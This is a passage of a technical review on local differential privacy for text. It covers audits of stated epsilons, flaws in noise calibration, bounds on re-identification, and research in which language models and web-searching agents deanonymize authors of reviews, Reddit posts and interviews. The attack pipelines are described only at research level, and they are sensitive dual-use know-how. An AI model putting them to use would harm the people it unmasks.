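Arcolezi and Gambs (2023), in *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, audited methods that estimate how many people chose each item on a list. They measured how often the observer names x when the input was x (the true positive rate) and how often the observer names x when the input was x′ (the false positive rate). Epsilon is at least the logarithm of their ratio. They tested stated epsilons from 0.25 to 10 on lists of 25 to 200 items, with a million trials per setting, which raised the largest epsilon the audit could detect to about 12.

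The measured privacy loss of Warner's randomised response, extended to longer lists, was close to its stated epsilon throughout. For most other protocols, it was well below the stated epsilon, by a factor of up to 2.5 for lists of 25 items and up to 5 for lists of 200. The gap was similar for repeated reports. Composition allows a total epsilon of 125 after 500 reports at 0.25 each, but no protocol's measured loss reached even the cap of 12.

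An audit can measure a low epsilon because of the observer's strategy. In binary local hashing, each device picks a random function that assigns every item a 0 or a 1, then sends the function and the bit for its own item. Arcolezi and Gambs removed the noise from this protocol, making epsilon infinite, and still measured less than 1. Their observer guesses at random among all the items that match the bit. With 100 items, about 50 match, so the observer names a given item only about twice as often when it is the true one as when it isn't. An observer choosing between two known items does better, because half the time the function gives them different bits and the report then reveals the item with certainty. Arcolezi and Gambs interpret the low value as a possible privacy gain from hashing, but that gain holds only against an observer who hasn't already narrowed down the items.

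When an audit measures a privacy loss above the stated epsilon, it has found a real fault. One audit found such a fault in pure-LDP, a Python package that reports each person's choice as a row of noisy bits. The code sometimes set the true item's bit to 1 in one step and failed to set it back in a later one, so that bit was 1 too often. For one of the two affected protocols, the formulas give a true epsilon of about 1.2 when the stated epsilon is 0.25. The audit missed the fault at stated epsilons of 1 and above. The package's author fixed it in version 1.2.0.

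### Moving the audit to text

Texts are harder to audit than survey answers because nobody can list all possible inputs, some pairs of texts are much easier to tell apart than others, and each trial may require running a language model. Li and colleagues, whose comparison of six text rewriters was discussed earlier, built an audit for text called TeDA (Text Distinguishability Audit). Each trial draws one text from a dataset and a second that is as unlike it as possible, to make the observer's task easy. The mechanism rewrites one of them, and the observer guesses which one it was. One method, DP-MLM, needed about 18 hours on a single graphics processor for a million trials, so the main results use 10,000, which limits the epsilon they can measure to 7.54. At that speed, measuring an epsilon of 20 would take about five years.

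Li and colleagues used three observers. The first is Qwen3-8B, a small language model that reads the rewritten text and both candidates. The second embeds all three texts with a public encoder and picks the candidate closer to the rewrite. The third skips the rewritten text and compares the noisy vector inside the mechanism with the clean vectors of the two candidates. It applies only to ADePT and DP-BART, which add noise to a vector. (The audit used a version of ADePT with the sensitivity error corrected.)

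The other four methods make random choices instead. A language model normally scores every possible next token and picks one with probability proportional to e^(score / T), where T is the temperature. If the program clips the scores to a range of width Δ and sets T to 2Δ/ε, the choice of one token satisfies differential privacy. A small ε means a high temperature and nearly random words.

| Method | What it randomises | What the stated epsilon covers | Loss measured on the text |
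|---|---|---|---|
| ADePT | Sentence vector | Sentence | Near 0 |
| DP-BART | Sentence vector | Sentence | Near 0, with a dip at the largest epsilon |
| DP-ST | Subject–verb–object triples, replaced from a public collection | Triple | Between the two groups |
| DP-Paraphrase | Each token that a fine-tuned GPT-2 writes | Token | Higher, but flat |
| DP-Prompt | Each token that FLAN-T5 writes | Token | Higher, rising with epsilon |
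| DP-MLM | A replacement for each token | Token | Higher, rising with epsilon |

The datasets were airline enquiries (ATIS), film-review sentences (SST-2), voice-assistant requests (SNIPS) and Trustpilot reviews, and the stated epsilons ran up to 2,500. DP-ST appears only in the Trustpilot results, because the other texts don't reliably contain the triples it needs. The methods ranked in roughly the same order under both text-based observers on all four datasets, and the order held with similar or random candidate pairs and with up to 16 candidates.

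Much of the difference between the groups comes from the unit of protection. At a stated epsilon of 1,000 per token, a 12-token request has a total of up to 12,000. At that setting, DP-Prompt returned one review almost word for word, including the writer's plea not to share their name or email address, while ADePT turned the same review into a string of unrelated words. *Leveraging Semantic Triples for Private Document Generation with Local Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), the DP-ST paper, converts a base epsilon of 1 into 59 for an average Trustpilot review and 575 for an average Reuters article. But when Li and colleagues converted the token-level figures on ATIS into sentence totals, the order of the methods stayed the same, so the unit doesn't explain all of the difference.

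The two text-based observers, a language model and an encoder, caught different leaks. DP-MLM turned "flights from indianapolis to seattle washington" into "moving from india to salt washing". The language model identified the source from the surviving sentence pattern, but the encoder did not. In a DP-Prompt example, only the encoder identified the source. Combining both kinds of evidence would probably reveal more privacy loss than either observer measured.

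### Why decoding can hide a leak

For ADePT and DP-BART, the privacy loss measured for the third observer, on the noisy vector, rose steadily with epsilon and came close to the cap, so at large epsilons this observer could nearly always name the source. The other two observers learned almost nothing from the text produced with the same noise.

The noise in DP-BART can be longer than the vector and still hide little. At a stated epsilon of 250, Li and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.41, so the noise is more than twice as long as the vector. But the noise is spread over roughly 3,700 coordinates. An observer guessing which of two texts produced the noisy vector can be misled only by the part of the noise along the line between the two texts' original vectors. If those vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the observer guesses wrong less than once in ten million tries.

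The reported ratios also cast doubt on the stated epsilons. They grow in proportion to epsilon, from 0.41 at 250 to 1.60 at 1,000 and 4.07 at 2,500. For the pruned DP-BART's sensitivity of 12.1 and a delta of 0.00001, they match the classical Gaussian formula to within about 2%, but that formula gives too little noise at large epsilons. Li and colleagues write that they used the exact calibration, which would give a ratio of about 0.32 at epsilon 1,000. If the audit used the noise the ratios imply, the true epsilon at that setting was about 22,000. Li and colleagues may have used the classical formula only for this analysis, and checking their code could settle it. Either way, identification would be nearly certain, because even with correct noise at epsilon 1,000 the observer in the example above would be wrong only about once in 100,000 tries.

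By the post-processing rule, turning the vector into text can't increase the leak, and it often destroys information. DP-BART's decoder, which writes the text, was trained on public web text. When it can't decode a vector into meaningful text, it produces stock phrases from its training data, so two very different vectors can lead to equally irrelevant sentences. If only the text leaves the device, some of this information loss does protect privacy, although the formal guarantee doesn't cover it. If the system sends the embedding itself, the server holds the vector, and the third observer's result applies.

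Even for the text, near-zero measurements may understate the privacy loss, because both observers look for a resemblance between the rewrite and its source. Li and colleagues print three DP-BART runs on each of two reviews at epsilon 1,000. All three rewrites of a video-game review begin "It's that time of the year again!" and all three of the other review begin "If you live", though neither opening has anything to do with its review. DP-BART is public, so an observer could run it many times on both candidates and see which one tends to produce the text they received. Nobody in this audit tried that, but it would probably be an easy way to tell which of these two reviews a rewrite came from.

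### Accuracy, gender and two odd curves

Li and colleagues also trained classifiers on the rewritten texts at epsilons of 250, 1,000 and 2,500, and found that the measured loss predicted the texts' usefulness better than the stated epsilon did. ADePT and DP-BART, whose measured losses were near zero, substantially worsened intent classification on SNIPS and sentiment classification on Trustpilot. The token-level methods kept more accuracy, and classifiers trained on their output were better at inferring a reviewer's gender.

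The gender result is weaker evidence about privacy than it looks, because the classifiers were trained on rewritten reviews but tested on the original ones. This measures whether a model can still learn from rewritten text how men and women write. A real attacker would have the victim's rewritten text and could train on rewritten examples to match, which may give a different result.

Two of the curves did not rise with epsilon as they should. DP-BART's measured loss on the decoded text fell between epsilon 1,000 and 2,500, although the third observer could identify the vector more easily. With less noise, the decoder began to produce generic web text that varied from run to run, such as the notice that precedes a television transcript. Its output also became less useful at that point.

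DP-Paraphrase's curve was flat because its GPT-2 model, trained to paraphrase on short image captions, writes captions whatever input it receives. Asked to rewrite a request to play music, it produced sentences like "The people are on the internet". At epsilon 2,500, it gave "The" a 72% probability of being the first word, while the request's actual first word, "listen", never got more than about 0.2% at any setting. The low leakage comes from this mismatch, and a better-matched model with the same stated epsilon might leak far more.

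### Setting noise by attack success

Metric privacy makes stated epsilons even harder to compare, because their values depend on the unit of distance. *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models* (Faustini, Fernandes et al., 2025) therefore compares mechanisms by how well attacks work against them. These mechanisms add noise to gradients during training, so the results apply to fine-tuned models and shared gradients. The paper does not directly measure released embeddings, but its method could be used for them too.

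They first looked for an attack whose success falls smoothly as noise increases. Membership inference, which guesses whether a text was in the training data, did not meet this requirement. They then tried two attacks that rebuild training sentences from the gradients devices share when training a model together. The table shows their results for BERT on CoLA, the grammar test. A membership inference score of 50 is equivalent to guessing, and the other two columns give ROUGE-L, the overlap with the original sentence.

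| Stated epsilon | Membership inference (AUC) | Decepticons attack (ROUGE-L) | LAMP attack (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 52.2 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 48.7 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 100,000 | 48.8 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 48.7 | 0.001 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 48.7 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 48.6 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

An auditor with only the first column couldn't tell an epsilon of 100 from one of a million. The second attack fails with even a very small amount of noise. Only LAMP gives a usable scale, and it works only on BERT models.

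Faustini and colleagues then compared Gaussian noise with directional noise from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which STAMP applies to tokens. To compare them without using epsilon, they plotted each model's accuracy against the attack's success. Neither type of noise was better overall. Against Decepticons, directional noise did better for BERT on the two datasets of short texts, and Gaussian noise did better on long film reviews.

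This kind of scale has the same faults as the attack score it is based on. For example, an attack reconstructed "Who has seen my snorkel?" as "whokel scene has mynorkel?", which reveals the question but has the same ROUGE-L score (0.222) as a jumble of words reconstructed from another sentence. Faustini and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested how well ROUGE-L agrees with people's judgement of a reconstruction.

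### Does low measured leakage justify a large epsilon?

Large epsilons are normal in research on text. *Inspecting the Representation Manifold of Differentially-Private Text* (Arnold, 2025) lists recommended epsilons of about 10 for word-level replacement, 100 for temperature sampling and 1,000 for DP-BART. Some of these apply to a single word, so the total for a whole text is much larger. At such values the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing, so the case that these methods protect privacy has to rest on measurements.

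*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) argues that adding noise to embeddings at a small epsilon in a high-dimensional space destroys the meaning of the text. It reports that at a metric epsilon of 75, its reconstruction attack still scored below 0.25 on ROUGE-L. For vectors of length 1, that epsilon allows a privacy loss of up to 150 for each vector sent. The low score doesn't show that two candidate sentences would be hard to tell apart.

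A second argument is that the guarantee assumes an unrealistically well-informed attacker, who knows all but one of the records in a dataset. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, instead model an attacker who knows only the population the records came from. For some populations, a mechanism with an epsilon of 7.5 protects against this attacker as well as an epsilon of 0.1 would, and the attacker is right at most 52.5% of the time instead of 99.9%.

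This is a good argument in the central model, but it fails in the local model because the attacker's uncertainty is about other people's records, and a locally privatised embedding contains none. Lowy and colleagues prove that for a dataset of one record, their notion matches ordinary differential privacy except for a factor of two in delta.

The observer is still uncertain about the text itself, and a large epsilon reveals less when there are many candidate texts, as with exact recovery. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) gives the example of someone who reports an emoji from a list of 3,790 by randomised response. An epsilon of 9.3 makes the report correct 75% of the time, but it would give almost no protection against an observer who had narrowed the choice to two. A designer can rarely know in advance how many candidates an observer will have.

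Critics of large epsilons object mainly to treating a measurement as a guarantee. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) cites a warning by Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, and co-workers that reasoning about the meaning of differential privacy "becomes unsound" when epsilon is large. The paper also warns that developers may use the label to suggest a protection that no longer exists. Cyffers, who thinks the field worries too much about exact values of epsilon, agrees on this point. Measurements against known attacks are unlikely to stay valid, and they have no rules for post-processing or composition, so the combined loss from two separately audited releases is unknown.

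Attacks have become more effective, with DAEI improving on Vec2Text. In 2019, *Stolen Memories* tested a stronger membership attack on models trained with differential privacy and concluded that the benefits of large epsilons "cannot be taken for granted". Someone who sends an embedding can't withdraw it when a better attack appears, so the measured privacy loss has to hold for as long as the text is sensitive.

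Heavily noised text can still be less exposed than raw text, even at a large epsilon. Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2025), in *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting*, built a rewriter that replaces each sentence with a language model's guess at what could stand there, without adding any noise. It kept the texts more useful than the differentially private methods did, including DP-BART at epsilons of 500 and 1,000, but it did not protect them better against the attacks. At those epsilons the noise visibly hinders the attacks that researchers have tried, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee against the ones they haven't.

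## Re-identification: what the guarantee covers and what it leaves open

Suppose an observer holds one noisy embedding with no name on it and knows that one of 10,000 people wrote the text behind it. If all 10,000 seem equally likely at first, the odds on any one of them are 1 to 9,999. Under pure LDP for whole texts, seeing the embedding can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so the observer's certainty about a particular person can't exceed

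e^ε / (e^ε + 9,999)

The table gives this limit, and the same limit for a larger and a smaller group.

| Epsilon | 1,000,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.03% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 0.015% | 1.5% | 89% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 69% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 99.998% | almost 100% |

The definition of LDP compares texts, not people, so moving from one to the other takes a short argument. Write P(x | a) for the probability that person a writes text x. If a is the author, the chance that the device's output falls in a set S is an average over all the texts a might write:

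Pr[S | a] = Σ P(x | a) · Pr[M(x) ∈ S]

An average lies between the smallest and largest of the values averaged. Under LDP, the largest value of Pr[M(x) ∈ S] is at most e^ε times the smallest, so the averages for two people also differ by at most that factor.

The limit holds however people write, even if the observer has read everything that all 10,000 candidates ever published. A delta above zero raises this limit on the observer's average success rate by at most delta, but a rare output may still identify someone with certainty.

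Text without noise has no such limit, and a single text is now often enough to identify its author. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave language models one text and a short prompt, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Nobody had published these reviews or their authors' names, so the model can't have memorised the answers. It also named the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. When it reported confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time on the recent public texts.

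A model's ability to identify a writer depends on how much of that person's writing it was trained on. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of the stories by authors it rated as very familiar, and of none of the 91 stories by unknown authors. People can't undo this exposure by deleting old posts, because existing models have already learned from them.

Desai and colleagues did not test such an attack on noised vectors, but the formula shows how noise would limit it. If all 3,342 reviewers were equally likely beforehand, naming 55% of them correctly would require a privacy loss of at least 8.3. No model could name more than about 4% of the reviewers from vectors released at a text-level epsilon of 5, or more than 0.08% at epsilon 1.

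### Traits and writing style

The same averaging argument covers anything about the author that a text might reveal, such as being a woman or having depression. The average is then over texts written by people with that trait, rather than texts written by person a. At epsilon 1, if two groups are equally common, an observer can guess the author's group correctly at most 73% of the time. If 1% of users have some trait, the probability an observer assigns to a given user having it can rise to at most 2.7%.

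Maheshwari and colleagues point out that the guarantee limits the leakage of every attribute, so the designer doesn't have to list the sensitive ones in advance. Writing style is protected too. A formal letter and a message full of slang are neighbours, as any two texts are, so an observer can learn little from the vector about which style produced it.

They also measured how much a correctly noised encoder leaks in practice. Their system, FEDERATE, combines the L1 normalisation and Laplace noise described earlier with adversarial training, which trains a second classifier to predict a sensitive trait from the vector and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. The encoder and classifiers are trained on public data rather than on users' raw texts.

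The first test used 200,000 tweets. The task was to predict sentiment, and the trait was whether the author wrote in African American or Standard American English. The researchers skewed the training tweets so that sentiment and dialect matched 80% of the time, which meant that keeping dialect information in the vectors would help predict sentiment. The second test used 393,423 short biographies. The task was to pick one of 28 occupations, and the trait was gender. To measure leakage, the researchers trained a new two-layer network to predict the trait from the released vectors and measured its accuracy.

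| Method | Dialect predicted | Sentiment accuracy | Gender predicted | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 86.6% | 72.1% | 75.9% | 79.3% |
| Adversarial training only | 88.1% | 75.2% | 69.5% | 79.0% |
| Noise only | 66.3% | 71.5% | 62.2% | 77.9% |
| Both (FEDERATE) | 61.7% | 75.2% | 56.9% | 77.8% |

Adversarial training alone did nothing to hide dialect. It trains the encoder against one particular classifier, and a new classifier trained afterwards could still detect dialect. Noise also hinders new classifiers. The combination of adversarial training and noise leaked least on both text datasets, but noise alone hid the private trait somewhat better on two non-text datasets (photo attributes and census records).

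The search for the best settings used epsilons from 8 to 20. Even at 8, the formal limit on guessing an evenly split trait is 99.97% accuracy, so the theorem doesn't explain why the two-layer network reached only 62%. More likely, the noise left little capacity for information, and training made the encoder use most of it for the task. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how well a stronger attacker would do.

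### What a large epsilon allows

At epsilon 20, the limit for 10,000 candidates is 99.998%, so the guarantee permits near-certain identification. How close an observer gets to the limit depends on the mechanism. Randomised response over a list of 10,000 possible messages reaches it exactly. At epsilon 10, it reports the true message 69% of the time, and an observer who knows which person would send which message identifies the sender with the same probability.

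Gaussian noise protects people much better at the same epsilon. Suppose the observer knows the exact text that each of the 10,000 people would have sent, and the embeddings have length 1 and are roughly perpendicular to one another. With 768 numbers, epsilon 10 and a delta of 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1 per entry. The observer's best guess is then right about 0.3% of the time, 30 times better than chance but far below 69%. If the standard deviation is 0.1 instead, epsilon is about 284 and the best guess is almost always right.

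Epsilon alone doesn't determine the identification rate, so a designer who wants to defend an epsilon of 10 has to publish the mechanism and calculate its rate. The 0.3% figure is for a single vector from one person.

### Noise per word or per unit of distance

Under a guarantee for single words, two texts by different authors aren't neighbours, so the 10,000-candidate limit has to use the total epsilon for the whole text. For a 100-word message at epsilon 1 per word, the total can reach 100, which makes the limit useless. Metric privacy has a similar problem because its bound loosens as the distance between the texts grows.

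Mattern and colleagues show how a metric can hide an increase in the permitted privacy loss. In their example, two versions of a four-word sentence differ only in whether "today" comes first or last, so an observer learns only where the author likes to put expressions of time. If "and will get a coffee" is added to both sentences, with "today" still at the end of the second, the stylistic difference is the same. But every word after the first has shifted by one position, so the word-by-word distance more than doubles. The permitted privacy loss grows with that distance, while the stated epsilon stays the same.

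Word-by-word noise also preserves the structure of the text. Each output word replaces one input word in the same position, so a writer's long sentences with many subordinate clauses keep that form. Mattern and colleagues cite earlier work that identified authors from grammatical structure alone.

A mechanism that works from a fixed list of embeddings also leaks information through words that aren't on the list, because it can't add noise to them. Passing such a word through unchanged breaks the guarantee, and rare words are often the most identifying. Deleting the word shortens the output, which also breaks a guarantee that holds only for texts of equal length.

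Mattern and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell which of ten prolific reviewers had written a noised film review. They scored the attacks with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. One attacker trained a BERT classifier on original reviews. The other knew the noise method and trained on noised reviews. The table shows the results for the nearest-word mechanism with 50-dimensional GloVe embeddings.

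| Epsilon | Author, attacker trained on originals | Author, attacker trained on noised text | Sentiment, classifier trained on noised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| No noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

The first test alone would make the noise look effective. The second is fairer because a published method lets any attacker make training data. In the second test, the noise damaged the legitimate use more than the attack. At epsilon 6, the sentiment classifier had lost more than two thirds of its score and the author classifier about 40%. On Yelp reviews, the informed attacker scored 0.32 to 0.68, against 0.80 without noise.

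A second mechanism, which used a vocabulary of only about 10,000 words, let the informed attacker score 0.97 or 0.98 on film reviews at every epsilon. The researchers had set it to skip words outside that vocabulary, which probably explains most of the attacker's high scores.

Their own alternative was a paraphraser built on GPT-2, which chooses each word at random with a temperature that sets epsilon. The informed attacker scored 0.62 to 0.66 on the paraphrased film reviews, and sentiment scores were 0.40 to 0.43. These figures barely changed as the stated epsilon per word rose from 0.05 to 10, which is hard to reconcile with the method as described. The privacy argument confines the model's word scores to between 0 and 1. At epsilon 0.05 the temperature is 20, so no word could be more than 5% likelier than any other, and the output should have been almost random words. Yet it scored as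 more fluent than the original reviews on the paper's own measure. The program probably either didn't confine the scores this way or limited the choice of words by some other rule. In either case, the stated epsilon is doubtful.

Attackers can also use a language model to repair the noised text before trying to identify its author. In *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who knows the noise method and has three texts similar to the target. The attacker adds noise to those three texts, shows a language model each noised version with its original, and asks it to restore the target in the same way. A separate classifier then guesses the author from the restored text.

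The next table shows the share of authors that the classifier identified before and after GPT-4o mini restored the text. The Yelp reviews came from 10 authors and the Enron emails from 28. The word-replacement method 1-Diffractor adds its noise along a one-dimensional list of words.

| Texts and method | Epsilon per word | Attacker trained on originals | Attacker trained on text treated the same way |
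|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, nearest-word | 1 | 20% → 11% | 74% → 26% |
| Yelp, nearest-word | 20 | 56% → 52% | 84% → 77% |
| Yelp, 1-Diffractor | 0.1 | 47% → 59% | 88% → 81% |
| Enron, nearest-word | 10 | 12% → 23% | 28% → 26% |
| Enron, 1-Diffractor | 0.1 | 9% → 29% | 27% → 25% |

Without noise, the rates were 95% for Yelp and 38% for Enron. Restoration mostly helped the attacker who had trained on ordinary writing, probably because it makes the noised text look like ordinary writing again. It hurt the attacker who had trained on noised text, probably because the language model wrote over any of the author's quirks that had survived. This fits the post-processing rule. Restoration can't add information about the author, but it can make the remaining information easier for a particular classifier to use.

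The 74% for Yelp at epsilon 1 is surprising, since noise that strong should replace nearly every word with an unrelated one. Part of the reason may be that every review got the same total budget of 208. That is 1 per word for a review of average length but about 10 per word for a 20-word review, so short reviews kept more of their words. The method also preserved the length of each review.

Their third dataset, 709 posts by 50 people on a mental-health forum, can't show much about author identification, because even on the original posts the classifier did no better than always naming the most frequent poster. It does show that a higher similarity score can be misleading. At epsilon 1 per word, restoration by Llama 3.3 raised the average similarity between the output and the original post from 0.08 to 0.41. But when the researchers ranked all the posts by similarity, the matching post was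 no nearer the top than before. The model had apparently written a typical post for such a forum without recovering what any particular person had said.

### Many texts by one person

A text-level guarantee covers one text, but people usually send a service more than one. To identify one person among 10,000 with 99% certainty, an observer needs the odds to change by a factor of about 990,000, which takes an epsilon of at least 13.8. An epsilon of 1 per text rules that out for one text but not for fourteen, because their epsilons add up to 14.

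Few observers could identify an author from fourteen texts. Suppose the average embeddings of any two authors are 0.5 apart, and each text's embedding has Gaussian noise added at epsilon 1. Averaging the embeddings reduces the noise, but by a rough calculation an observer would still need about 20,000 texts to pick the right author out of 10,000 with 99% reliability. At epsilon 10 per text, the observer would need about 360. With a noise standard deviation of 0.01, one text is enough if it is typical of its author. A busy customer-service account or a diary app could accumulate a few hundred texts within a year.

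An attack on clean text shows how much a long record gives away. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took the comments of 5,000 Reddit users and split each person's history into an earlier and a later profile, with a gap of a year between them. They added 5,000 profiles of other people to the later set, so the attack had to match each earlier profile to one of 10,000. It worked in four steps:

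1. A language model summarised each profile into a list of personal details, such as interests, demographics and writing style.
2. An encoder turned the summaries into embeddings, and a search found the 15 closest later profiles for each earlier one.
3. The model that had written the summaries chose the best match among the 15.
4. Another model compared the proposed matches with each other in pairs, which ranked them from most to least plausible.

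When the attackers kept only the top-ranked matches, at 99% precision, they still identified a third of the users. An older method that compared which forums people used identified almost nobody at that precision. The embedding search alone put the right profile among the first 15 about 80% of the time. A database of embeddings without added noise can therefore often narrow the search for a person to a few candidates, even if nobody reconstructs any text from it.

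The attack succeeded more often on people who had written more. In a separate test on film forums, it linked 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more, and 90% of its matches were correct. The test profiles came from people who kept one account, so people who try to keep two identities separate may be harder to link.

Removing the account name from each message doesn't prevent the epsilons from adding up, because an observer may be able to tell which messages come from the same person. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) studied users who send prompts to an AI company through a service that hides their identity. It reports that standard clustering methods grouped the anonymous conversations by author with a score of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores 0.1 to 0.3. Tools that rewrote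 the prompts to hide the author had a negligible effect.

The remedy within differential privacy is to apply the guarantee to the person rather than to each text. The device sets a total epsilon, such as 5, for everything its owner will ever send and divides it among the texts. With 100 texts, each gets an epsilon of 0.05, and an observer choosing between two possible messages is right at most 51.2% of the time. At that level, a server can still learn from a very large number of people, but it can do nothing useful for the individual sender.

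### Data that travels with the vector

In most services the user has logged in, so the server can already identify who sent the vector, and the 10,000-candidate calculation is irrelevant. The guarantee still limits what the vector reveals about the message, but adding noise to the embedding cannot hide the sender.

Even when a service strips the names, other fields may narrow down the candidates. Suppose a company with 10,000 employees runs an anonymous survey and collects each answer as a noisy embedding at epsilon 5. An observer's chance of identifying an author is at most 1.5%. If every record also has a department and a time of submission, and only 20 people in that department were at work then, the limit rises to 89%. Epsilon and the factor by which the vector can change the odds are the same in both cases, but the observer starts from 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 10,000.

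The label "complaint, dermatology, Leeds" on a vector gives the server's operator most of what they might want to know. The language setting, the network address and the choice to send a message at all can also identify someone. A designer has to remove such fields, make them less precise (recording the week instead of the minute), or randomise them and add their epsilon to the total.

Even people who study these leaks can easily overlook them. In an early run of their experiment, Desai and colleagues queried a model through a command-line tool. When the model correctly identified the account holder as the writer of a text, it quoted the account holder's email address. The researchers then moved nearly all their queries to a plain programming interface to keep such details from the model.

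### Facts about a population, and texts by other people

LDP limits what an observer learns from one person's own release, but not what the observer learns about people in general, which is the purpose of collecting the data. Suppose an insurer trains a model on 100,000 noised messages and finds that customers who ask certain questions often have diabetes. It can then apply the finding to someone who asked the same questions on a public forum but never sent a noised message. This doesn't break the guarantee, because the inference doesn't depend on that person taking part. TeDA's gender test measured this kind of learning by training classifiers on rewritten reviews and using them to predict the gender of people whose reviews had not been rewritten.

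When someone sends a noised vector, the limit on what it reveals still applies however much the observer knows about the population. Even an insurer certain of the link between the questions and the disease can't tell from a single vector at epsilon 1 whether a particular customer asked those questions.

Privacy is harder to protect when other people write about someone. If four siblings each write about their mother's illness at epsilon 5, an observer who knows they are related can combine the four vectors, and the odds that she is ill can change by a factor of up to e^20. She has sent nothing, so she has no privacy budget that could limit this. The guarantee applies to each text as if it concerned only its author, which is often wrong for a family, a workplace or a small town.

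### Removing names and other identifiers

The usual way to anonymise text is to delete the names, addresses and numbers in it. This stops anyone from reading the author's identity directly from the text, and it reduces accuracy very little. But it provides no bound on identification, because the remaining text may still identify one person.

Lermen and colleagues tested re-identification on 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They had a language model remove names, handles and links from a summary of each person's posts, then gave the result to an agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 people (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right, at a cost of one to four dollars per person. People who link their accounts openly are probably easier to find than most, so the rate for careful users would be lower.

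*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) directly compares name removal with differentially private rewriting. From 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published about how people use AI, they kept the 53 whose speakers an earlier attack had identified. They treated each transcript in several ways, then had three web-searching language models try to identify the speakers. To measure what the treatment preserved, they counted how many of 4,758 combinations of facts about the speakers and their views a reader could still recover.

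| Treatment | Speakers identified, of 53 (range over three attackers) | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, a tool that removes names and other identifiers | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite by a language model, short instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| One rewrite by a language model, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, the paper's own method | 0–7 | 72–76% |
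| DP-MLM, epsilon 10 per token | 0 | 0% |
| DP-MLM, epsilon 140 per token | 4–10 | 59% |

Attackers still identified between about half and three quarters of these speakers after Presidio had removed the identifiers. AURA uses a web-searching agent to find details that could identify a particular speaker, such as an unusual research topic, and then replaces only those passages with vaguer ones. It did better on both measures than differentially private rewriting at epsilon 140. For a single rewrite, the detailed instructions protected people less than the short ones, possibly because they also specified what to preserve.

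DP-MLM at epsilon 10 per token stopped every attack but also destroyed everything the researchers wanted to keep. Its formal guarantee is too weak to explain the protection, since the total epsilon for a 2,000-token transcript could reach 20,000. The attacks failed because the text had become useless. Only a guarantee with a small epsilon for the whole transcript would hold against a better attacker, and nobody has a method that leaves an interview readable at that setting. AURA has no such guarantee either, and Li and colleagues note that a stronger attacker may find clues that these three missed.

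With only 53 transcripts, small differences between rows mean little. All 53 speakers were identifiable before treatment, so the rates measure how well each treatment protects the most exposed people, not the share of all interviewees someone could identify.

Paraphrasing with AI isn't a reliable substitute for local differential privacy. Desai and colleagues found that paraphrasing protects authors only partly, because a text's content still helps identify its author after the wording has changed.

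A device can delete the names from a message before it computes the embedding and adds noise. This can't weaken a text-level guarantee, because that guarantee already holds for every pair of inputs, including the edited versions. The noise then obscures the clues that the deletion missed. Melo, Miranda and colleagues combine the two methods at the word level in *NERaseText*. A program finds the names of people, organisations and places, and these words get half the epsilon of the others. They point out that finding names isn't enough for differential privacy, because it involves no randomness.

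Their results also show how little the word-level budget achieves. At epsilon 1 per word, an earlier method that treats all words alike had a total epsilon, measured on the longest text, of 53 for film-review sentences and 431 for question-answering texts. Giving names a smaller share of the budget cut these totals to 47.5 and 373. At every setting tested, classifiers trained on the output were right 47% to 54% of the time on two-way choices, about the same as guessing. The formal guarantee stops ruling anything out at totals far below the largest one tested, 3,448, yet even at that total the text was useless for its purpose on these tests.

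## Systems in use, official guidance and surveys of users

Google and Apple have both used local differential privacy to collect statistics from their users' devices, mostly counts of short items, such as words or emoji, across a very large number of people. Counting suits the local model because the noise averages out.

### Google's RAPPOR

Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), in *RAPPOR*, described Google's system for learning which strings are common on users' machines, for example in the Chrome browser. The method has three steps, which *Building a RAPPOR with the Unknown* (2015) summarises:

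1. The device turns the string into a row of bits called a Bloom filter. A few hash functions, which map any string to a fixed but random-looking position, each set one bit to 1.
2. The device puts every bit through randomised response once and stores the result permanently.
3. Whenever the server asks for a report, the device puts the stored bits through randomised response again and sends this second version.

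Step 2 stops the server from averaging away the noise over many reports. If the device sent the stored row itself, the same unusual pattern of bits would arrive every time, like an ID number. Step 3 prevents this, so observers can't easily link one person's reports.

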